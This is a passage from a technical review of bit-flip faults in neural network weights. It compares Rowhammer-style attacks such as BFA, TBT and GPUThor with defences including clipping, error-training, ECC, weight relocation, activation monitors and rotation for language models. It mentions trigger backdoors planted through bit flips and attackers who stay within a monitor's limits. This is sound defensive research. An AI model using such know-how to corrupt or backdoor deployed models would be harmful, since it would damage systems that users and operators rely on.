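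Stutz and colleagues compared random training with adversarial bit error training (AdvBET). AdvBET differs only in that each step runs a short attack on the current weights and trains the network on the bit flips the attack finds. The table shows the worst robust test error they found on CIFAR-10. All the defended networks use a clipping limit of 0.05.

| Training | No errors | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
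|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping only | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random errors (2% of bits) | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and adversarial errors (160 flips) | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Training on random errors protects surprisingly well against deliberately chosen ones. At 320 bit flips it nearly halves the error compared with clipping alone, and at 160 and 480 flips it does about as well as adversarial training, even though it includes no attacks. At 640 flips every defence fails.

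The chosen flips are still far more damaging than random ones. An attacker does more harm with 160 chosen flips than about 1.1 million random flips do to the same network trained on random bit errors, which misclassifies 8.02% of images when that many flips, 2.5% of its bits, occur at random.

Training against more adversarial bit flips didn't extend the protection. A network trained on 320 flips misclassified 42.79% of images at 320 flips, much worse than the one trained on 160. Stutz and colleagues suspect that training becomes too difficult with so many flips, and they found it very sensitive to the attack's settings.

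Results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and TinyImageNet are less even:

| Training | MNIST, 80 flips | MNIST, 160 flips | TinyImageNet, 80 flips | TinyImageNet, 160 flips | TinyImageNet, 240 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 85.09% | 88.81% | 54.47% | 82.94% | 96.37% |
| Clipping and random errors | 10.13% | 69.90% | 58.11% | 76.74% | 99.94% |
| Clipping and adversarial errors | 10.10% | 19.44% | 52.91% | 61.06% | 97.73% |

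On MNIST, training with random errors in 20% of bits cuts the error under 80 deliberately chosen bit flips from 85.09% to 10.13%. Most of that benefit disappears at 160 flips, where adversarial training does far better. The exact flip counts are somewhat uncertain, because a table in the supplement lists the same 85.09% under 160 flips and 1.00% under 80.

On TinyImageNet, random training is worse than clipping alone at 80 flips, better at 160 and slightly worse at 240. The 80 flips added 15.8 points to the randomly trained network's error and 17.1 points to the error of the network with clipping alone. Random training therefore made the network a little more tolerant of flips, but not enough to make up for its higher error on intact memory, described earlier.

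### The attack sets the measurement

These figures are lower bounds on the damage an attack could do, because no search tries every combination of bits. On the clipped CIFAR-10 network, a targeted attack on all the weights with 320 flips produced an error of 35.20%, while an attack restricted to the first layer produced 60.76%. The first attack could have used the same flips as the second, so a perfect search over all the weights would have produced an error of at least 60.76%.

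An older attack, the bit-flip attack (BFA), produced an error of only 24.96% on the same clipped network with the same budget of 320 flips. The reported error from 320 flips could therefore be 25%, 35% or 61%, depending on the attack.

BFA also makes all the defences look stronger. Stutz and colleagues counted how many flips it needed to push the error to 90%:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Flips needed by BFA |
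|---|---|
| No defence, batch normalisation | 54 |
| No defence, group normalisation | 385 |
| Clipping, batch normalisation | 213 |
| Clipping, group normalisation | 1,725 |
| Clipping and random errors, group normalisation | 2,253 |
| Clipping and adversarial errors, group normalisation | 2,187 |

By this measure, training with random errors works as well as adversarial training, and the resulting network takes more than 2,000 flips to defeat. But the stronger attack raised that network's error to 80.36% with 640 flips. The ranking of the normalisation layers is probably more reliable, since the gap between them is about sevenfold or more and the ranking agrees with the results for random errors.

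### Why random training helps at all

Stutz and colleagues call their result counter-intuitive because training on random disturbances of the input image generally does not protect a network against deliberately chosen ones. They attribute the result to the number of flips. Training with random flips at a rate of 2% changes about 880,000 bits at a time, 110,000 of them top bits, whereas the attacker flips at most 640.

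The estimate at the start of this section gives this some support. If 110,000 top-bit flips each change the loss by a in a random direction, the typical total change is √110,000 × a, or about 330a. This is the same as the effect of 330 flips that all raise the loss. If all weights are equally sensitive, a network that has learned to tolerate the random flips can therefore tolerate a change in loss comparable to that from a few hundred chosen flips.

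However, the attacks do most of their damage in the first layer and the last, which produces the class scores. When Stutz and colleagues barred the attacker from both, 320 flips raised the clipped network's error from 5.34% to only 5.80%. The first layer has just 1,728 weights, so random training at 2% flips about 35 of its top bits at each step, while an attacker can spend all 320 flips there. Random training therefore prepares the network for errors in this layer much less well than the total of 880,000 suggests.

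The same arithmetic may explain why clipping alone fails on MNIST. The MNIST network's first layer has 288 weights, so 80 flips can change more than a quarter of them. A layer this small has little room to spread its computation over many weights.

Adversarial training places bit flips where the network is weak. With 320 flips confined to the first layer, the adversarially trained network has an error of 12.33%, compared with 60.76% for the clipped network. Flips in the last layer do the adversarially trained network the most damage, giving an error of 26.22%. Training on random flips, with a higher flip rate in the first and last layers, might provide some of the same benefit with less computation.

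### Does adversarial training protect against random errors?

There is much less evidence on whether defences against deliberately chosen errors hold against random ones. The detailed CIFAR-10 results for random errors cover networks with clipping and with random training, but not with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network would probably do reasonably well, because its clipping limit of 0.05 already protects well against random errors on its own. It is hard to guess whether adversarial training would add to this protection, because it exposes the network to 160 errors at a time, mostly in a few sensitive places, while a 1% error rate produces 440,000 errors throughout the network. Testing the existing networks on 50 random error patterns would answer the question without any new training.

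Adversarial training transfers from one attack to another. BFA was not used in training, but 320 BFA flips raised the adversarially trained network's error to only 15.53%, compared with 24.96% for clipping alone.

### Defences fitted to one attack

The binarisation defence stores each weight as a single bit, so a flip can only switch the weight between two values and can't make it unusually large. The researchers who proposed it reported that an untargeted attack needed 541 flips to break a binarised ResNet-20. Rakin and colleagues, a group that included several of them, then tried a targeted attack, which needed 35 flips according to Stutz and colleagues.

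The defence was the same in both attacks, and only the attacker's goal differed. An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss, but it can waste flips by raising the loss on images that the network already gets wrong. Stutz and colleagues saw BFA increase the error in steps of about ten percentage points, as the network began to give the same wrong answer for one class after another. A targeted attack aims for a single answer from the start. The untargeted attack therefore needed 541 flips as much because it was inefficient as because the network was robust.

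Stutz and colleagues compare their own figure of 2,253 flips with both 541 and 35. Comparing it with 541 is fair, allowing for the different networks, because both figures come from an untargeted attack, but the comparison with 35 is misleading. That figure comes from a targeted attack, and they don't give a count for the same attack on their own network.

*RA-BNN* (2021) extended binarisation to the activations, and its evaluation included both untargeted and targeted attacks. That was a clear improvement in testing, but two other targeted attacks later defeated it. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, compared four defences on ResNet-32 and CIFAR-10. One attack, TBT, plants a hidden response to a trigger pattern in the image. The other, TA-LBF, picks flips to change the answer for one particular image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

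| Defence | TBT | TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.78% | 100% |
| Binarised weights | 94.8% | 100% |
| Binarised weights and activations | 74.5% | 100% |
| Aegis (answers from randomly chosen early layers) | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Dummy layers and neurons | 8.11% | 1.9% |

Neither form of binarisation gave clear protection here. The two defences that did well add randomness while the network runs, so the attacker can't plan for the exact network that will process the image.

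### Hiding the sensitive bits

At a hardware security symposium in 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed a defence that uses dummy layers and neurons to try to turn chosen errors into random ones. Each time the network is loaded, the program inserts a random number of layers that pass their input through unchanged, and neurons whose weights are all zero. The network's answers stay the same, but its weights move to different places in memory, so an attacker who aims at the old location of a sensitive bit hits some other bit instead.

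The defence therefore directly exploits the difference between random and chosen errors. A few dozen misplaced flips should be harmless, since even an undefended eight-bit network had an error of only 5.10% with 0.05% of its bits wrong, or about 22,000 flips. The misplaced flips aren't quite random, though. If the insertions move eight-bit weights by whole bytes, a flip aimed at a top bit still hits the top bit of a different weight. That makes each flip more harmful than average, but it shouldn't matter much with so few flips.

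Yan and colleagues tested their defence against four attacks on the weights and two on program code, which they protect by inserting instructions that do nothing. Thirty bit flips cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20 from 85.36% to 11.46%, while the protected version kept an accuracy of 82.53%. The defence also reduced the success rate of the targeted attack from *T-BFA* on ResNet-34 from 99.83% to 10.43%.

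They also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works but not which random numbers it drew. This attacker flips every bit within a small distance, up to 11 positions, on either side of each original target. The attack's success rate rose to 22.9% on ResNet-34 but fell from 21.4% to 1.83% on ResNet-32. These opposite changes suggest that the result depends a good deal on the random layout.

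Knowing about the defence gave this attacker little advantage. One dummy layer for 16 channels adds 256 weights, which moves everything after it much further than 11 positions. The success rates were almost identical at every distance tested, as one would expect if the search never reached the bits that had moved. The experiment shows that guessing nearby positions is a poor strategy, but it gives little evidence about an attacker who learns part of the new layout.

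Yan and colleagues address that concern by proposing a new layout every ten minutes or so, so that an attacker has too little time to work out the current one and use it. But they estimate in one passage that flipping the bits takes several hours and in another that it takes dozens of seconds. Ten minutes is short enough only if the first estimate is right. A new layout takes less than a second to produce, so the layout could change more often, but this would need testing against an attacker working at realistic speed.

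For attacks on program code, widening the search did not reduce accuracy but caused more crashes and timeouts. In some systems a crash is safer than a wrong answer, but a self-driving car has to keep computing.

Clipping and adversarial training make the network less sensitive, so they still help when the attacker knows everything. Moving the weights protects the network only while the layout stays secret, so it would give almost no protection under the threat model of Stutz and colleagues, in which the attacker has full access to the network as it runs.

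Rahaman and colleagues also use a broad threat model for the recent defence *BARE-AI*, covering gradient-guided attacks, Rowhammer, voltage glitches and lasers, as well as single, clustered and burst errors. They argue that their monitor is not exposed to the same attacks as the weights. Even a monitor that is safe from tampering can miss harmful flips that keep the activation statistics looking normal, so a test needs an attacker who tries to stay within the monitor's limits. *SANAI* (2026), an error-correcting defence for language models, considers attackers who know its layout and reports that one who also holds its secret key can defeat the correction.

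### Which bits can an attacker really flip?

All these budgets are for an attacker who can flip any bit they choose. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that Rowhammer can't reach every bit and deliberately test an attacker slightly stronger than a real one.

The limit can be severe for a small network. In the graphics processor tests described earlier, Lin and colleagues measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. If each flip came from a different cell and the cells were evenly spread, between about 1 in 111,000 and 1 in 21,000 bits could flip. The main CIFAR-10 network, which has 44 million weight bits, would then have roughly 400 to 2,100 vulnerable bits, of which 50 to 260 would be top bits. The chance that the vulnerable bits include a particular set of 13 is practically zero, so the attacker has to settle for the most damaging flips available.

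Real attacks are still possible despite this restriction. Rakin and colleagues carried out theirs on a computer with an Intel i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory, using a program without special privileges. Larger models also give an attacker more bits to choose from. By the same calculation, a model with eight billion eight-bit weights would have between about 580,000 and 3 million vulnerable bits.

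A defender could try to keep sensitive weights out of weak cells. That requires profiling every device, and the protection would be lost whenever the system loaded the model at different addresses, because other weights would then occupy the weak cells. A defence that depends on where one machine's weak cells are is as specific to that machine as training on a single chip's errors is to that chip.

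Physical limits on which bits an attacker can flip are more useful as a safety margin. If a network tolerates 160 flips anywhere in its weights, it also tolerates 160 flips on a device where only some of those bits can be flipped, as long as the attack used in the test was strong enough to find the most damaging flips.

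## Do error-correcting codes and runtime checks depend on the fault pattern?

Clipping and training help a network tolerate wrong weights, whereas an error-correcting code (ECC) repairs the weights before the network uses them. The code's designer knows in advance exactly which errors it will repair. How well it protects the network depends on how many errors fall in the same memory word.

### How the common code works

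The usual error-correcting code adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Seven of them locate a wrong bit, and the eighth shows whether the number of wrong bits is odd or even.

The code locates an error by using the positions of the bits in the word, numbered from 1 upwards. Each position is a sum of different values from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Bit 6, for example, is 2 + 4. Each of these seven values defines a group, and a bit belongs to every group in its sum. When the hardware writes the word, it sets the check bits so that every group contains an even number of 1s. When it reads the word, it counts the 1s in each group again. If only bit 6 has flipped, groups 2 and 4 have odd counts, and 2 + 4 gives the position to repair.

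If bits 3 and 5 are both wrong, their effects on group 1 cancel, and groups 2 and 4 again point to bit 6, even though that bit is correct. The eighth check bit prevents the hardware from wrongly flipping it. This check bit covers the whole word, so one error makes the total count odd and two errors leave it even. When some groups are odd but the total is even, the hardware reports an error that it can't repair.

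Three errors can go undetected. If bit 9 is wrong as well, groups 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the total are all odd. A single error in bit 15 would give the same result, so the hardware flips bit 15 and the word now has four errors.

### Errors that fall independently

If each of the 64 data bits is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of two or more errors in a word is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ − 64 × p × (1 − p)⁶³.

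An error stays unrepaired if any of the other 63 bits in its word is also wrong, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶³. The table gives both quantities:

| Bit error rate | Words with two or more errors | Errors left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 6.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.63% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 0.006% |

(The check bits can fail too, which raises the first figure from 13.5% to 16.2%.)

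The main CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues fills about 690,000 such words. At an error rate of one in a million, the chance that any of them has two or more errors is roughly 1 in 700. At 1%, about 93,000 of them do.

Even with 1% of bits wrong, the code would halve the number of errors. This would help, because the undefended network misclassified 32% of images with 1% of its bits wrong and 11% with 0.5% wrong. But the system would have to keep running after errors it can't repair, and many systems stop the program instead.

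### Errors that share a word

The figure of two in a billion is only correct if errors are independent. If 1% of faults flipped two bits of the same word, then at an error rate of one in a million, about 640 words in a billion would have a double error. That is 320 times as many, although the bit error rate would hardly change.

The code can fully correct some clustered patterns. In the earlier example of an array 64 bits wide and 512 rows deep, a weak column of sign bits gave 512 errors of the worst kind. If each row is one word, every word has a single error and the code corrects them all. If the same 512 errors were scattered at random, the code would leave about 63% of them uncorrected. But if a second column fails completely, every row has two errors and the code can't correct any of them.

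Records from large computers show that double errors are uncommon but do happen. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 NVIDIA graphics processors over 855 days. Memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the processor hardware. Their logs don't include single-bit errors, which the code repairs automatically, so they can't be used to work out what share of faults hit several bits. At the error rates of healthy memory, two independent errors would almost never occur in the same word, so most double errors in such logs probably come from faults that damage several bits at once.

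After a double error, these processors replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. The A100 and H100, two of the three models studied, also stop the programs that were using the faulty row. Cui and colleagues found that these measures limited the effect on applications 70.6% of the time. In one case, the measures failed, nobody reset the processor, and the errors continued for 17 days. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* reports that every double error on the Summit supercomputer ended the job that was running.

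*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a neutron-beam study of stacked graphics memory, describes the relative rate of multi-bit errors as worsening. According to the paper, a code that could survive the failure of a whole memory device is impractical for graphics processors, because each access takes all its data from one device. The beam also damaged some cells and caused intermittent errors that natural radiation would not, so beam results need careful filtering before they are used to estimate multi-bit error rates.

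ECC also does not protect against faults outside the memory it covers. In beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, it cut the total error rate about tenfold but did not reduce the errors that changed what a network detected.

### GPUThor

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised owners of its graphics processors to turn on ECC to protect against Rowhammer (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). The attack known at the time produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto defeated ECC on an RTX A6000 with an attack that produces thousands of times as many.

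They first counted flips with ECC off, in four banks of memory on each of four processors. They concluded that the code on these processors protects blocks of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, so two flips in one block are enough to defeat the repair. If N flips fall at random among M blocks, about N² / (2M) pairs should share a block. The last column applies this formula to the average flip count of each processor:

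| Processor | Average flips per bank | Double flips found in four banks | Expected if flips fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 4,548 | 13 | 10 |
| A4500 | 4,689 | 15 | 10 |
| A5000 | 23,597 | 306 | 266 |
| A6000 | 14,311 | 53 | 49 |

The counts are close to what random scatter would give. Part of the excess must come from differences between banks, because a bank with twice the flips has about four times the pairs. So the attack defeats the code mainly through the number of flips, with little sign of clustering. There were also two triple flips, both on the A5000, where random scatter would give about 0.5, but two are too few to show whether triples cluster.

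NVIDIA's advice was reasonable when it was given. At 16 flips per gigabyte, one would expect about two double flips in a million gigabytes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so at the A6000's new rate of 114,488 flips per gigabyte, one would expect 98 double flips in every gigabyte. This fault pattern is outside the range where the code works.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour. Each stopped every program on the processor until a reset. They also found one triple flip that the hardware treated as a single error, so it flipped a fourth bit while trying to repair it. They used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer. The A6000 was the only one of the four models on which they could turn ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction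 Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack as working with ECC enabled on all four.

Their description of the code may be slightly incomplete. They infer eight check bits per 128 data bits, but detecting every double error in a block that size takes at least nine. The code might therefore miscorrect some pairs of bit flips without warning, although they report no such cases.

ECC still makes it much harder to damage a network by flipping chosen weights. On the A6000, it reduced about 57,000 usable flips to one silent error, whose location the attacker could not freely choose. But an attacker who controls the host computer can overwrite the weights directly.

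### Zeroing implausible values

Koppula and colleagues used a check that needs no extra bits. The hardware checks each number it loads and replaces any outside the network's normal range with zero. For networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, this raised the tolerable bit error rate from about one in ten million to one in a thousand.

The gain is so large because nearly all the extreme damage comes from a single bit. In any number smaller than 2, the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes the number enormous. Here is what some flips do to a weight of 0.5, assuming that plausible weights lie between −2 and 2:

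| Flipped bit | Weight after the flip | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Yes |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | No |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | No |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | No |

A network with 40 million weights has 40 million top exponent bits. At an error rate of one in ten million, about four of them flip, and without the check, one flip may be enough to ruin the output. At one in a thousand, about 40,000 flip, but the check sets each affected weight to zero, and losing 0.1% of the weights this way does little harm.

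The check should transfer between chips because it doesn't depend on where errors occur, but it does depend on which way bits flip. A top exponent bit has to flip from 0 to 1 to produce a huge number. In the memory that Koppula and colleagues measured, a shorter wait favoured such flips, while a lower voltage favoured flips from 1 to 0. The check should therefore help more against timing errors than against voltage errors.

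The check can catch far fewer faults when the weights are quantised integers. Quantisation usually fits the scale to the largest weight in a layer, so almost every combination of bits is a plausible weight. In the example at the start of this report, a sign-bit flip turned 0.35 into −0.93, which is well within the range that eight bits can hold at that scale. A check could detect the change only if the layer's real weights lay in a narrower range.

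An attacker can also deliberately stay within the normal range. Rahaman and colleagues tested an attack that flips only the sign bits of large floating-point weights. A hundred flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 29.3% without changing the size of any weight.

### Check bits hidden in the weights

Stronger codes can repair several errors per word, but each additional error they can repair requires more check bits. *SANAI* avoids using extra memory by storing the check bits in the network itself:

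1. Flip bits in one layer at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.
2. Protect the top three to five bits of each weight in the most sensitive layers with a strong code.
3. Write the check bits into the lowest bits of weights in the other layers, called carriers, using a secret key.

In the tests with random errors, each codeword (a group of data bits with its check bits) holds 48 data bits and 88 check bits, and the code can repair up to 12 errors per codeword. The carriers have room to protect about 48% of the weights.

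For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy at 93.1% with an error rate of 12%, compared with 95.1% on intact memory. But the errors occurred only in the protected layers, which held 19.3% of the weights. Across the whole network, about 2.3% of the bits were wrong, which is close to the 2.5% that the best clipped networks tolerated without an error-correcting code.

*SANAI* justifies error-free carriers by arguing that errors from low voltage and Rowhammer are localised. At low voltage, keeping the carriers error-free would mean storing them in separate memory at full voltage. They make up four-fifths of this network, so most of the energy saving would be lost. With Rowhammer, an attacker could target the carriers too.

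When errors hit every layer at a rate of 12%, accuracy was 89.3% with protection and 10.8% without it. The protected accuracy is higher than simple arithmetic suggests, because a codeword with all 136 bits exposed has 16 errors on average, so most codewords should be beyond repair. With clean carriers, the same calculation puts only about 0.35% of codewords beyond repair. It would help to know how many codewords the code repaired in this test.

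The tests also covered bursts of errors and deliberately chosen flips. With bursts at an error rate of 6%, accuracy was 94.5%. For the chosen flips, the experimenters used a lighter code that repairs up to four errors per codeword, and compared two ways of assigning weights to codewords. With neighbouring weights grouped together, 500 flips put more errors in 22 codewords than the code could repair, including 14 in one codeword, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. When the secret key scattered the weights among codewords, the same 500 flips put at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9%. Both tests used the same code, so the difference came from how many errors fell in the same codeword.

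Scattering doesn't help unprotected layers. On ImageNet, with 10% of ResNet-18 protected, the code repaired every codeword after 500 flips, but accuracy was only 1.5% because other flips had hit the unprotected 90% of the network.

A choice of layers that works for one version of the network can also fail for another. With a quantisation method that learns its scales during training, protecting 18.6% of ResNet-18 gave only 27.4% accuracy at an error rate of 12%, while protecting 36.6% gave 85.8%. The protection therefore transfers to new error locations only while the carriers stay mostly intact, it covers all the sensitive layers and the key stays secret.

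### Monitoring activations

*BARE-AI* looks for the effects of memory faults on a network's activations instead of checking the stored bits. Before deployment, Rahaman and colleagues record statistics of each layer's activations in an intact network, such as the share of values near zero, and train a small classifier to distinguish them from those of a damaged network. If the classifier flags the running network as damaged, the system finds the layers that have changed most and resets any weight in them that is unusually far from the layer's average.

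The cost doesn't grow with the number of flips. Rahaman and colleagues estimate under 3% more energy and about 10% more time per run.

Detection transferred well between kinds of error. A classifier trained on deliberately chosen bit flips was right 95.5% of the time on such flips and 93.8% of the time on random ones. Its accuracy rose from 91.3% with one random flip to 97.4% with eight. It averaged 94.8% when moved to a different image dataset or network.

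The type of bit that flips matters more. Accuracy was 95% to 98% for exponent bits and 90% to 93% for sign bits, but only 70% to 75% for fraction bits. Flips in fraction bits usually do little damage, so missing them may be acceptable.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Their rate was 3% to 4% in the tests with a few random flips. Suppose one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, and the monitor catches 95% of faults with a false alarm rate of 3%. Only about one alarm in 300 would then be real. The system would need to confirm an alarm, perhaps over several inputs, before changing any weights.

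Repair works best when the damaged weights are extreme. After 15 flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, repair brought it back to 67.4%. After the attack on 100 sign bits, it raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%. Rahaman and colleagues describe sign-flipped weights as outliers that their repair should catch. But if a layer's average weight is near zero, flipping a weight's sign leaves it about as far from the average as before. A threshold that removes the flipped weights would then also remove healthy weights of the same size.

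This relies on the stored statistics still describing normal operation. A camera that moves from daylight to night might shift the activations without any memory fault, and Rahaman and colleagues leave handling such harmless changes to future work. The monitor also has to stay intact. They argue that Rowhammer can't reach it because it sits in on-chip SRAM, but low voltage and radiation can flip bits there too. Since the monitor needs only a few kilobytes, they suggest protecting it with the same eight check bits per 64 bits that they consider inadequate for the network's weights.

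## Do the findings hold for large language models?

Most of the results on training and clipping come from image classifiers with a few million weights. Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one), can have hundreds of billions. Training with bit errors takes a lot of computation at that size. In language models, a few activation channels (positions in the list of values passed between layers) also carry far larger values than the rest, which gives some individual bits unusual influence.

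### Training a language model with errors

The extra computation in random bit error training matters much more for a language model than for a small classifier. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) calls adversarial training and fine-tuning computationally infeasible for models with billions of weights, and *ReaLM* (2025) calls fine-tuning with faults prohibitive.

Training large language models to tolerate memory faults may still be practical, because similar training has already worked against the noise in analogue hardware. *Analog Foundation Models* describes adapting models such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to this noise, with performance comparable to a version using four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) reduce the work further in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* by leaving the original weights fixed and training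 a small set of additional ones. Their method improved results on noisy hardware for Llama models with up to eight billion weights.

However, both methods deal with analogue noise rather than bit flips. Published cases of language models trained on new random bit errors to make them more robust are hard to find. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* injected bit flips while training a model with 60 million weights, but only to measure the damage. AICrossSim's *Random Bitflip on CLM* provides scripts that flip bits in the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B after training. An obvious next experiment would be to inject new bit errors into a language model's fixed weights while training a small set of additional weights.

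### Rare collapses under random flips

The usual measure of damage to a language model is perplexity, which shows how poorly the model predicts a text. If the model gives probability P(xᵢ) to the token that actually comes at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ)).

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/25 has a perplexity of 25, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

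Liu and Chen tested OPT-125M, a small language model with a normal perplexity of about 25 when stored with eight-bit weights. They generated 500 random fault patterns by flipping each bit in the model's linear layers with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 204,000 flips per pattern. Most patterns left perplexity near normal, but 26 raised it above 100, and the worst raised it to 6,442.

Liu and Chen then narrowed down the errors in some of the worst patterns and replayed them one at a time. Single flips were enough to reproduce the collapse. In one case, flipping the sign bit of one weight raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480.

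The failure rate gives a rough idea of how many such bits there are. If K bits can each ruin the model alone, a random pattern misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^K. K would have to be about 180, out of 680 million bits, for 5.2% of patterns to fail at p = 0.0003. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-7B, which failed under 3.4% of patterns, has about 115 such bits out of 52 billion. These estimates assume that single bits caused all the failures, which Liu and Chen checked only in representative cases.

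If the estimate for OPT-125M is right, the model's failure rate is almost proportional to p when p is low. With one error per 100,000 bits, about 1 pattern in 550 would ruin the model. An average over a few dozen patterns could easily include none of these.

### Why one bit can do so much damage

In the cases that Liu and Chen traced, the harmful flips all hit weights that multiply the same activation channel, number 706. Its values reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a weight changes by ΔW, the output of its layer changes by

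Δy = x × ΔW,

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. The same error therefore disturbs the output about 30 times as much on channel 706 as on an ordinary channel. Weight clipping limits ΔW but does nothing directly about x.

Two larger models gave similar results. A single sign-bit flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.13 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, the affected weight multiplied the most extreme channel in its layer.

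An extreme channel can't be the whole explanation. In the layer where Liu and Chen verified the OPT-125M fault, channel 706 feeds 3,072 weights. A random pattern at their error rate would flip the sign bit of at least one of them about 60% of the time, but only 5.2% of patterns caused a collapse. Most sign-bit flips on this channel therefore can't be enough to cause a collapse, presumably because the output they disturb has less effect on later layers.

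### How Rotated Robustness works

Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness (RoR), spreads the extreme channels over many others without retraining the model:

1. Run ordinary text through the intact model and record the largest absolute value on each input channel of each linear layer. Liu and Chen used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens.
2. Rank the channels by this value, and decide how widely to mix each one. Extreme channels get the most mixing.
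3. Build a matrix Q that reorders the channels, mixes them in pairs at several levels and changes some signs.
4. Multiply the weights by Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, once before deployment, and quantise the result to eight bits.
5. While the model runs, multiply the activations by Q before they enter the layer.

Q is orthogonal, which means that Q × Qᵀ is the identity matrix, so the two multiplications cancel. If X holds the activations and W the weights, then

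XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The layer's output is exactly the same before rounding. Quantising the new weights introduces slightly different rounding errors.

For two channels, Q can turn the pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). This spreads an extreme value next to a zero across both channels, so (6, 0) becomes (4.24, 4.24). If the original weights are 0.3 and 0.1, the original output is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The new weights are 0.283 and 0.141, and the output is still 4.24 × 0.283 + 4.24 × 0.141 = 1.8. But an error of 1 in either new weight changes the output by 4.24, while the same error in the first original weight changes it by 6.

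Each further level of mixing doubles the number of channels that share the value and divides the value on each by √2. After nine levels, a value of 6 becomes 512 values of about 0.27, close to the values on ordinary channels. This guarantee applies to each channel's contribution separately, so contributions from several channels can still add up in the same place.

The rotation leaves the average squared disturbance unchanged. In the example, an error of 1 is equally likely to hit either weight. Without the rotation, it changes the output by 6 or 0, depending on which weight it hits. With the rotation, it changes the output by 4.24 either way. The average square is 18 in both cases. As long as the quantisation scale stays the same, rotation replaces rare, very large disturbances with common, moderate ones. This suits a language model that tolerates hundreds of thousands of small errors but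 may collapse after one large one.

### Random flips

Liu and Chen compared RoR with three other methods. Forget and Rewire (FaR) uses unimportant connections to share the work of important ones. RADAR stores a short signature for each group of 512 weights and suppresses groups whose signature has changed. Like RoR, QuaRot-Had rotates weights and activations, but it comes from work on low-bit quantisation and doesn't measure which channels are sensitive.

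All the methods faced the same 1,000 random patterns, again with 3 errors per 10,000 bits. The table gives the worst perplexity, followed in brackets by the number of patterns that pushed it above 100:

| Model | No defence | FaR | RADAR | QuaRot-Had | RoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 225.89 (2) | 30.41 (0) | 70.5 million (1,000) | 15.49 (0) | 15.52 (0) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 152.54 (1) | 20.38 (0) | 2.45 million (1,000) | 12.21 (0) | 12.23 (0) |
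| Llama-2-7B | 933.57 (1) | 9.24 (0) | 105,000 (1,000) | 6.35 (0) | 6.36 (0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32,500 (34) | 11.38 (0) | 299,000 (1,000) | 8.39 (0) | 8.43 (0) |

RoR had no failures, but on three of the four models the undefended version failed only once or twice in 1,000 patterns. The worst perplexities are stronger evidence. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.18 when intact, and the worst of 1,000 patterns raised it to 6.36 with RoR and to 934 without a defence. The test did not include OPT-125M, the model whose collapses prompted the method.

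QuaRot-Had did just as well, so any thorough rotation seems to be enough against random flips. Neither rotation uses information about where the errors are, which helps explain why both work on so many different fault patterns.

RADAR is a clear example of a defence against chosen errors that doesn't transfer to random ones. A group of 512 eight-bit weights has 4,096 bits, so at this error rate about 71% of groups contain at least one flip. RADAR suppresses every group in which it detects an error, which can remove much of the model here but removes very little when there are only a few chosen flips.

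### Guided flips and an informed attacker

Liu and Chen chose errors using the gradient-guided search behind BFA, with up to 100 bit flips on each of eight models. They reran the search for every defence, using the gradients of the weights as stored.

Between 2 and 18 flips pushed the undefended models' perplexity above 100. FaR failed within 46 flips on every model, and RADAR within 100. On the five largest models, both rotations stayed below 100 throughout. The three smallest separated them:

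| Model | Flips to pass 100 with QuaRot-Had | Flips to pass 100 with RoR |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | More than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |

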